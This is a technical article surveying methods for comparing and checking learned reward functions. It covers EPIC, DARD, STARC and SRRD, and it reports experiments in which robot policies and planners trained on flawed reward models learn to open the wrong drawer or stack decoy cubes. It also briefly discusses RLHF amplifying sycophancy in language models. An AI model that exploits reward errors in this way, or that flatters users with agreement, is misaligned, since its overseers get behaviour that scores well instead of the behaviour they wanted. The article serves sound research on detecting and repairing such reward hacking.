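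In the first four rows, distances measured in the original maze predicted which rewards would also work in the changed one. The researchers designed Mirage to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal, much like a reward for reaching the place where a cup used to be. Random actions rarely lead to that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so on either set of transitions alone, Mirage looks better than the reward learned by regression. Only the mixture of expert and random actions reveals the flaw, because the expert's actions get the point around the wall and the random ones make it stray from the expert's route.

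The reliability of an EPIC score therefore depends on its coverage distribution. This also explains how Tien's group could get a better score on the training data for a Feeding reward that was worse in the states the agent visited.

### Impossible and missing transitions

Another weakness of EPIC's canonical form is that it pairs states at random, so the reward model has to score impossible transitions, such as a home robot jumping across a room. This is deliberate, since a transition that is impossible in one environment might be possible in another. But the scores are arbitrary if the network wasn't trained on similar transitions.

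In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained policies on two learned rewards in a version of Reacher. The policy trained on a reward fitted by regression earned a return of 82.3, about the same as one trained on the true reward, while the policy trained on a preference-learned reward earned only 32.8. Yet on transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance from the true reward was larger for the regression reward (0.18) than for the preference-learned one (0.17).

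Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the extra states from a model of the environment, so the agent could reach them from s or s′. DARD ranked the two correctly, with 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences, but the gap is small for a loss of 50 points of return. A learned model of the environment worked nearly as well as the simulator. DARD works less well when all nearby transitions earn almost the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. This is common in robotics, where time steps are short and the reward is often the negative of the distance to a goal.

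In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, and that neither earlier distance has the guarantees one would want. They propose Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances that also ignore differences in reward that average out over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose that releasing the cup lands it on the tray 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for landing and 0 for missing averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0.75 for landing and 1 for missing, even though it favours missing. As long as the 80% holds, every policy earns the same average reward under both, so STARC treats them as equal. If a slippery tray reduced the chance to 50%, the averages would differ, at 0.5 and 0.875.

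One member of the family computes its canonical form as

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment and V is the value, under R, of some fixed policy such as acting at random. Potential shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so it drops out. The method then scales both canonical rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

In a finite environment, a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range of possible returns. EPIC's regret bound depends instead on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return.

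Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built in the same way, or 0.873 with a different measure of size. The estimates were much rougher in Reacher, which has continuous states. A potential-shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 but was estimated at 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target got 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the 0.90 alone would not show an engineer that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

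The method in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) deals with missing data. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. When a dataset lacks most of the rewards needed for EPIC's averages, the shaping no longer cancels. The paper demonstrates this with eight states and randomly shaped versions of a single reward. With all transitions present, the canonical value of one transition was the same every time. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

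Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four averages to the canonical form, chosen so that most of the required transitions follow paths that occur in the data. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the leftover shaping is at most M/(3Z) on their relative scale, compared with 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that almost no transitions are missing along those paths.

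They also used the distances to recognise which of several agents a reward came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. These tests show that SRRD can handle shaping when data are scarce, but no formula can correct for a spot that nobody visited, and the tests don't show that SRRD would detect a reward like Mirage.

| Distance | Changes it ignores | What it needs besides the two rewards |
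|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, positive scaling | Varied transitions, and rewards for arbitrary pairs of states |
| DARD | Shaping, positive scaling | Varied transitions and a model of the environment |
| STARC | Shaping, positive scaling, moving reward between possible next states | Samples from the environment and the value of a fixed policy |
| SRRD | Shaping, positive scaling | Recorded transitions, with gaps allowed |

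Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because computing a value function can take nearly as much work as training a policy, and these distances were meant to avoid policy training.

All four compare a learned reward with a reference. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave's group suggest comparing models trained by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. But if all the models learned from recordings in which the laptop never moved, they may well share the same mistake. A metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses preference orderings over sets of trajectories instead. In endless tasks, potential shaping leaves these orderings unchanged if the sets have the same distribution of starting states.

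### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the same theorem without a reference reward. If many rewards are equivalent to the learned one, an auditor may as well look at the simplest of them. Their algorithm searches for a potential Φ that minimises a cost J:

minimise J(r′), where r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

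They represent Φ as a table or a small neural network and adjust it by gradient descent. They treat the reward model as a black box and use only the numbers it returns. One cost function is the average size of the rewards, |r′|, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. Each also has a logarithmic version, such as log(1 + |r′|) for the first.

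The line A, B, C is small enough to solve by hand. This table shows the first cost applied to its five possible moves, with the potential of C kept at zero.

| Move | True reward | Shaped, Φ(B) = 5 | Shaped, after preprocessing | Plain bonus of 0.2, after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
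| B to C | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The large numbers around B disappear from the shaped reward, leaving a small penalty for every move except the two that lead to C. This reward is equivalent to the true one and easy to read, though it differs from what the designer wrote. With the plain bonus, one positive number remains, for staying at B, and this is the fault. No potential can remove it without increasing the penalty for other moves.

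Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid, with one reward for reaching a goal and another for following a diagonal path to it. They disguised both rewards with several potentials, including random ones, and the method recovered rewards close to the originals.

Preprocessing did much less for learned rewards. The goal tended to stand out a little more in rewards learned from preferences, but the pictures were still very noisy. Rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning remained even further from the true reward. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, preprocessing made preference-learned rewards clearly simpler, especially when the simulated rater had judged by a shaped reward, but some noise remained. Since the same procedure completely removed simple shaping from the true reward, the researchers think the remaining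 noise reflects real errors in the learned models.

Potential shaping accounts for only part of what is wrong with a typical learned reward. The researchers judged the results from plots and did not test whether the simpler rewards help people find faults.

### Changed environments and unfinished training

Potential shaping is safe in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Many other errors are harmless only in some environments. For example, with the plain bonus of 0.05 at B, waiting there is worth 0.5 and going on to C is worth 1, so the robot goes on. If somebody moves C to eight steps from B and the reward model stays the same, going on is worth only 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so the robot stays at B.

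Gleave's group give a similar example with two rewards on a 3-by-3 grid. One marks a path and the other puts a cliff beside it. When the agent always moves as intended, both rewards have the same best policy, so the difference would not be visible in a trained policy. On a slippery grid, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a safer row and incurs a small penalty. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

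The shaped reward on the line also has fixed values, such as 4.5 for reaching B and −0.5 for each step of waiting, that cancel only for a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If an engineer reuses this reward to train an agent with γ = 0.8, the agent gets a higher return for waiting at B (4.5 − 2 = 2.5) than for taking the path to C (4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3).

The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a real agent may never reach. Jenner and Gleave warn that an algorithm may learn different policies from a reward and its simplified equivalent, because shaping can make learning easier or harder. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate, the Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*,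 proved that shaping with Φ has the same effect as leaving the reward unshaped and adding Φ(s) to all the starting Q-values in state s. For the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave identically. A good potential therefore helps the agent learn by giving it better starting estimates, while a potential based on an object's old position gives it wrong ones.

On the line, both actions at B, waiting and going to C, would start with a Q-value of 5. Suppose the robot always picks the action with the higher value, waits if the values are equal, and moves each estimate halfway towards its new target. In the first episode it waits once and then goes to C, which leaves waiting with a value of 4.75 and going to C with a value of 3. In the second episode it waits nine times before the value of waiting drops below 3, and in the third it waits eight times. It stops waiting for good only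 after the ninth episode. If an engineer stopped training after the third episode, waiting would have a value of 1.99 and going to C a value of 1.5, so the finished robot would stay at the object's old position forever, although its reward was exactly equivalent to the true one.

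## How does training turn a scoring error into behaviour?

The instruction tests showed that Robometer often failed to identify which drawer an instruction referred to, but not what a robot would do after training on its scores. *CriticHack*, published by Jiaxuan Luo and four co-authors in October 2026, tested this by training the same policy on learned rewards and on the true reward, then counting how often each version opened the wrong drawer. Training on Robometer's scores made the robot open the right drawer more often, but also the wrong one.

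### Two reward models for robots

Robometer, the model by Liang and colleagues, builds on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and adds three outputs. For each video frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one follows the instruction better. The researchers trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. To make the scores depend on the instruction, they also paired videos with instructions for different tasks and trained the model to predict zero progress on these pairs.

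RoboReward-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model by Lee and colleagues, scores whole videos. Because robot datasets contain few failures, the researchers made some from successful recordings. They cut some videos short, and for others they had language models write a new instruction that the robot had fulfilled only partly or not at all. Under their scoring rules, a robot that handles the wrong object should get a 1, the lowest score.

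On 2,831 test videos with human-checked labels, RoboReward-8B was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of 22 models. When Lee's group used it to train a real robot arm to open a drawer, the success rate rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the reward. In simulation, the group also found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated with the performance of policies trained on it, with a coefficient of 0.83.

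Liang's group found a problem with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model when they trained a real robot to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack and put it on the table. RoboReward reported success 51 times, but 45 of these reports were false, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer reported success 18 times and was right every time. Training raised the robot's success rate from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, so Robometer appeared to have solved the problem of wrong objects.

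### The wrong drawer

Luo's group used a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The robot is told to open the middle drawer, and it succeeds if that drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. If it fails and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further, the execution counts as a wrong-object failure. In most other failures, the robot makes little progress with any drawer.

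The robot had a diffusion policy, a neural network that refines random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements. The researchers trained this policy on demonstrations, without any learned reward, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 episodes per run. In some runs, the reward at the end of each episode was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames. In the control runs, it was true completion, calculated as the distance the middle drawer was open divided by 54 millimetres, capped at 1. Since everything else stayed the same, a consistent difference in the results must come from the reward.

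Every trained policy was tested on the same 512 starting conditions, and outcomes were determined from the drawers' exact positions, which the reward models did not receive. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of executions and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
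|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. If the reward made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups of five runs would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. Policies trained with the Robometer reward ended up about as far from the initial policy as those trained with the completion reward, so the increase in failures was not simply due to larger changes in the policy.

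Robometer's developers recommend a different return, in which the robot receives the predicted progress as a reward, incurs a penalty of 1 per step, and stops as soon as the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. Three runs with this return raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points and success by 5.7. In a separate collection of drawer executions, the stopping rule would have ended 89% of the wrong-object failures and 73% of the successes. It would also have ended the wrong-object failures earlier on average, at step 236 rather than 295, so they would have incurred a smaller total penalty.

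The researchers then built the cabinet at full size and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 robot arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the arm had wrong-object failures 8.3% of the time with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on completion. It is fairly clear that training on Robometer led to more of these failures than training on completion, but the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with completion, though with so few trials these increases could be due to chance.

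### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Before training, an engineer would normally check whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Robometer had an apparently good AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 executions, but successes outscored wrong-object failures with a probability of only 0.539, little better than guessing.

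The overall figure hides this because it is an average over all failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which successes outscored 91.4% of the time:

(72/424) · 0.539 + (352/424) · 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Luo's group found something close to this with a second initial policy. That policy had already had some training on learned rewards, so other researchers might well have used it. Across all the executions collected in that study, the overall AUROC was still 0.813, even though a success outscored a wrong-object failure only 37% of the time and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions were wrong-object failures.

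The engineer would watch the success rate during training, but it wouldn't reveal the problem either. Tien's feeding robot performed much worse than one trained on the true reward, but the robot here does get better at its task. Its success rate rises by 10 points, and without the true reward for comparison, the engineer can't know that it might have risen by 14.

Results from the second initial policy also show where the additional wrong-object failures came from. The researchers compared each execution before and after training on Robometer, from the same starting conditions. Over five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while 45 successes became wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mainly replaced executions in which the robot achieved little with ones in which it opened some drawer, rather than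 making it switch from the right drawer to the wrong one.

### The exponential tilt

A simple model of fine-tuning explains this pattern. Let p₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces trajectory τ, and p(τ) the probability after training. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

average of r(τ) under p − β · KL(p, p₀).

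The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p, p₀), is the average of log[p(τ)/p₀(τ)] under p. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so a small β means strong optimization.

To find the best p, define a new distribution

p*(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β log[p*(τ)/p₀(τ)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

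β log Z − β · KL(p, p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is highest when p equals p*. The best policy therefore produces each trajectory with its old probability times exp(r(τ)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived this exponential tilt for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole trajectories.

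In the drawer task, Robometer gave the initial policy's successes a mean score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The mean over all executions was 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. Suppose every execution scores the mean of its class and 1/β = 2.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(2 · score) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
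| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The fifth column adds up to 2.08, and dividing each entry by this total gives the final shares. Successes have the highest score, but wrong-object failures become more common along with them, while the other failures become less common. Training with a reward model that ranks the outcomes in the right order can therefore still make a bad outcome more frequent.

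Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the mean of all executions, and its share grows in proportion to the difference. For wrong-object failures, the difference is 0.61 − 0.32 = 0.29, so at 1/β = 0.1 their share grows by about 2.9% of its old value, from 14.1% to 14.5%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. If a share q of the initial model's answers agree and the rest correct the user, the tilt changes the agreeing share by

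q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over correcting ones. If q is zero, nothing changes, because the tilt only reweights what the model already does. With public reward models, agreeing answers had the higher mean reward for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts that contained a mistaken belief. The researchers then had a program draw several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and less common on the others.

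### How well the tilt predicts training

The worked example treats the reward as constant within each class, but real scores vary within a class, and strong optimization favours whichever class contains the highest individual scores. The example therefore becomes misleading when optimization is strong. At 1/β = 100, the same calculation would give 96% successes and 4% wrong-object failures, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that strong enough optimization would fix the problem.

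Luo's group observed this in a smaller experiment, in which they froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences as the policy's starting point. In two drawer runs with one of the training methods, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences. Out of 64 executions, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, which an engineer watching the success rate would have noticed.

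Not every reward and task had the problem. Of 20 selector runs with Robometer or an older image-language model, 11 significantly increased wrong-object failures. None of the six drawer runs with the older model did. The tilt tracked these differences well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures. However, the researchers set β for each prediction to match the run's actual increase in reward.

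The tilt is less accurate when training changes the whole policy, and it predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. It predicted that training on Robometer would increase success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points, based on the individual scores of the 512 initial executions. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For another reward, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. One reason for these errors is that full training can create new behaviour, whereas the formula can only change how often the old behaviour occurs. The training method also limited the size of each update and did not use the penalty in the formula.

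### What an outcome competes with

Comparing an outcome's score with the mean over all executions works for the drawer task because opening the upper drawer can replace almost anything else the robot might have done. This comparison would have been wrong for a second task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a blue or almost identically red decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. If training made it prefer the other position, it would stack the decoy in cases where it had previously stacked the target, or the reverse. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks.

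When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. Luo's group made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it:

- With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted more decoy stacks, and Robometer training raised them from 20% to 69% of executions. Training on the true reward eliminated them.
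- With the two cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73. The researchers predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.
- In the last arrangement, the target was in the first position again, but the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Since the policy used the same preference for positions with both decoys, the researchers predicted that it would come to prefer the target's position. Decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

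In the swapped arrangement, the mean over all executions was only 0.34. Decoy stacks scored well above it, so the rule from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. Using the rule requires knowing how the policy makes its choices, which may be hard to find out for a more complicated robot.

The mixed arrangement also suggests a way to train the robot to choose correctly despite the scoring error. Robometer still scored near-red decoys in the second position too highly, but adding episodes with a blue decoy made the robot choose the right cube in both cases. This worked because the policy couldn't easily learn a separate preference for each colour. A more flexible policy might learn separate preferences and still choose the near-red decoy.

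### A check before training

The rule needs only executions of the initial policy, so an engineer can apply it before spending anything on training. *CriticHack* proposes four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the executions with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the executions they compete with.

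The table lists all nine studies in which the researchers applied the check and then trained the whole policy. The last column compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change after training on the true reward.

| Task and start | Reward | Mean score, wrong object / competitors | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object rate | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer | 0.61 / 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
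| Drawer, demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 / 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer with step costs | 0.70 / 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second initial policy | Robometer | 0.70 / 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 / 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.67 / 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
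| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.52 / 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | Robometer | 0.45 / 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 / 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The other two were for Robometer on the drawer task, one for each initial policy. The check takes 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the executions from video. On videos of the real robot arm before fine-tuning, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have detected the problem there too.

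Nine correct predictions are encouraging, but the studies are not independent. They cover two simple tasks and three initial policies, with between one and eight training runs per reward. Only one of the studies included RoboReward-8B, and the trials on the robot arm covered only the drawer task. Someone also has to think of the bad outcome in advance to label it. In principle, an engineer could use the same check for a robot that sometimes reaches for where a cup used to be, by labelling those executions separately, but Luo's group did not test such a case.

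If a reward fails the check, training more cautiously is unlikely to help. From the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training on Robometer, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points at the same stages, so stopping early would have made both increases smaller.

The reward itself has to change. One option is to train a small classifier to recognise successful executions. Luo's group trained one on 384 executions labelled by the simulator. Starting from the second initial policy, training on the classifier's reward alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score made no measurable difference. However, the classifier needs new labels for every task, which a general reward model is meant to avoid.

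### Putting the other objects back

The other repair needs no labels. A wrong-object failure scores well because the robot has moved something that isn't named in the instruction. After each execution, a program therefore takes the simulator's record of the eight moments that Robometer will score. It returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object as recorded, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the same instruction.

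If the robot has pulled out the upper drawer, the re-rendered images show that drawer back in its original, partly open position, the middle drawer still closed, and the gripper empty. On the initial policy's executions, re-rendering reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19. The mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, because the middle drawer stays open in their images.

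Outdated information caused the errors in this article's earlier examples, but here the old positions remove an error. The upper drawer's position is irrelevant to whether the robot has opened the middle one, so holding it fixed removes only information that Robometer's scores should not have depended on. Holding the middle drawer's position fixed would make the reward useless.

In the drawer task, training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded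 about as often.

Luo's group also trained policies on images that they had rendered again without moving anything back, because rendering alone might have changed the scores. In the stacking task, three such runs ended with 47, 88 and 91 decoy stacks out of 128. A drawer run ended with 133 wrong-object failures out of 512, up from 72. The difference therefore came from moving the objects back.

A simpler rule, also tested, set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 millimetre. It failed because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful executions had nudged another drawer by more than that. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

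The method needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object and can produce new images with some objects moved. The policies in the robot trials received all their reward-based training in simulation. Training directly on a real robot would require editing the camera images convincingly, which the study did not test.

Moving the objects back could also cause trouble in tasks where the robot must move an object the instruction doesn't mention. If the instruction is to fetch a cup from a cupboard, the program would close the cupboard door again in the images, possibly with the robot's arm through it. The reward also can't discourage damage to unnamed objects, because a vase the robot knocked over would be standing again before Robometer scored the images. In the drawer task, the share of executions in which the robot opened the upper drawer, whether or not it also opened the middle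 one, still rose by 4.7 points. Training on true completion raised it by 5.0 points, since that reward doesn't depend on the upper drawer either.

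## How do these errors mislead an agent that plans ahead?

The robots in the drawer experiments changed their behaviour over thousands of scored executions. A scoring error can mislead a planning agent much sooner, because the agent searches for high-scoring behaviour every time it acts.

Planning requires a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the usual division of labour. The world model predicts the consequences of hypothetical actions, and the planner determines how to generate, evaluate and improve sequences of actions. For a robot with a learned reward, one round of planning goes as follows:

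1. Turn the latest camera images into a description of the current state.
2. Generate some action sequences, often several hundred.
3. Predict the states that each sequence would lead to.
4. Score those imagined states with the reward model and add up the scores.
5. Carry out the first action of the best plan, look again and start over.

Most of the experiments below use one of two planners. The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps the best-scoring sequences, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats this many times. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes a weighted average of all the sequences, with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). These weights are the exponential tilt from the previous section, with λ in place of β. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring sequences, making the search hard.

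### Why the best-looking plan is often overrated

Suppose one plan has a true return of 0.7 and the reward model scores it correctly. All the other plans have a true return of 0.5, but their scores are off by 0.3, up or down with equal probability. The scores are right on average, but any plan scored 0.8 will outrank the good plan.

| Number of worse plans | Chance that the planner picks one of them | Average true return |
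|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.525 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.50 |

With ten worse plans, the planner almost always chooses one that it scores at 0.8 but that yields 0.5. More search makes the result worse because it creates more chances for an overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

The errors of a learned reward are usually less random than this. A bonus for an object's old position raises the score of every plan that stops there, and the grid-world reward for not seeing a goal raises the score of every plan that reaches the goal-destroying object. The planner needs to generate only one such plan to encounter the error.

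Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, calculate how much harm such errors can do. Let e be the error in a plan's score and w the factor by which the planner raises or lowers the plan's weight, compared with giving all plans equal weight. The predicted gain from choosing plans this way exceeds the true gain by the average of (w − 1)(e − average e). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of e times the standard deviation of w, so

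true gain ≥ predicted gain − σₑ · s,

where σₑ and s are those two standard deviations. An error that is the same for all plans has no effect. If the planner chooses at random among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the planner has 256 plans and σₑ is 0.1. The top plan scores 1.4 above the average. Choosing it gives s ≈ 16, so the gain is guaranteed only to be at least 1.4 − 16 × 0.1 = −0.2, and the top plan may be worse than a random one. If the best 64 plans score 0.64 above the average, choosing one of them at random gives s = 1.73 and a guaranteed gain of 0.47. Random choice among the 64 is safer because no single error can affect the expected result much. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no way of choosing guarantees any gain.

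### Planning with rewards learned from preferences

Bakshi and Bose also tested planners with real learned rewards. They first trained a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, the MPPI planner made 256 noisy versions of the policy's next 20 actions and scored them with a reward model trained on preferences. In the main experiments, the true simulator predicted the outcomes, so a faulty world model could not explain the failures.

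| Task | Comparisons used to train the reward | True return, gentler → harder search |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 from crowd workers | 480 → 262 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 2,000 from crowd workers | 468 → 356 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 synthetic | 707 → 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 synthetic | 899 → 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 synthetic | 950 → 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000 synthetic | 977 → 319 |

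When the planner used the true reward in HalfCheetah, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980, so the search itself was not the problem. The Hopper result is less clear, because harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward. The return dropped because the robot often fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon.

The worst results came from human labels. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing their true returns, and 97.6% of the decided comparisons agreed with the true ranking. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the weakest search, but failed in all 20 at every setting with λ of 0.1 or less. Without search, the imitating policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

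The reward models were 75 to 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, so this standard check gave little warning of their errors. Those comparisons resemble the training clips, whereas the planner has to choose between variations of one plan that start from the same state. According to Bakshi and Bose, searching harder helps only while learned and true returns are positively correlated among the plans the planner already favours. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the number of comparisons needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to how much more the candidate plans vary than the labelled clips.

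The failures persisted with a learned world model and with a reward model that scored images. A simpler method could also fail, in which the robot samples several actions and executes the one with the highest learned score. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 actions was already worse than executing a single noisy action.

### A wrong reward or an outdated state

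An accurate reward model can still mislead a planner if the imagined state is out of date. Suppose a robot plans to close its gripper around a cup, but somebody has moved the cup 0.3 metres since the tracking program lost sight of it. The reward model correctly gives the imagined grasp a high score, but the real grasp would miss.

The appendix to Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, gives a bound that separates this kind of error from the reward model's own mistakes. Write z for the state that would really occur, ẑ for the imagined state, R for the true reward and R̂ for the learned one. Adding and subtracting R̂(z) gives

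R̂(ẑ) − R(z) = [R̂(ẑ) − R̂(z)] + [R̂(z) − R(z)].

The first bracket is the effect of imagining the wrong state, and the second is the reward model's error on the right state. If R̂ changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and its error on any state is at most ε, then

|R̂(ẑ) − R(z)| ≤ L · ‖ẑ − z‖ + ε.

For the cup, let L be 2 per metre and ε be 0.05. The error is then at most 2 · 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.65, of which 0.6 comes from the outdated position. Suppose the learned reward is 1 minus twice the distance in metres between gripper and cup. This reward is 1 for the imagined grasp but would be 0.4 for the cup's real position, so the outdated position causes an error of 0.6. A better reward model could remove at most 0.05 of the total.

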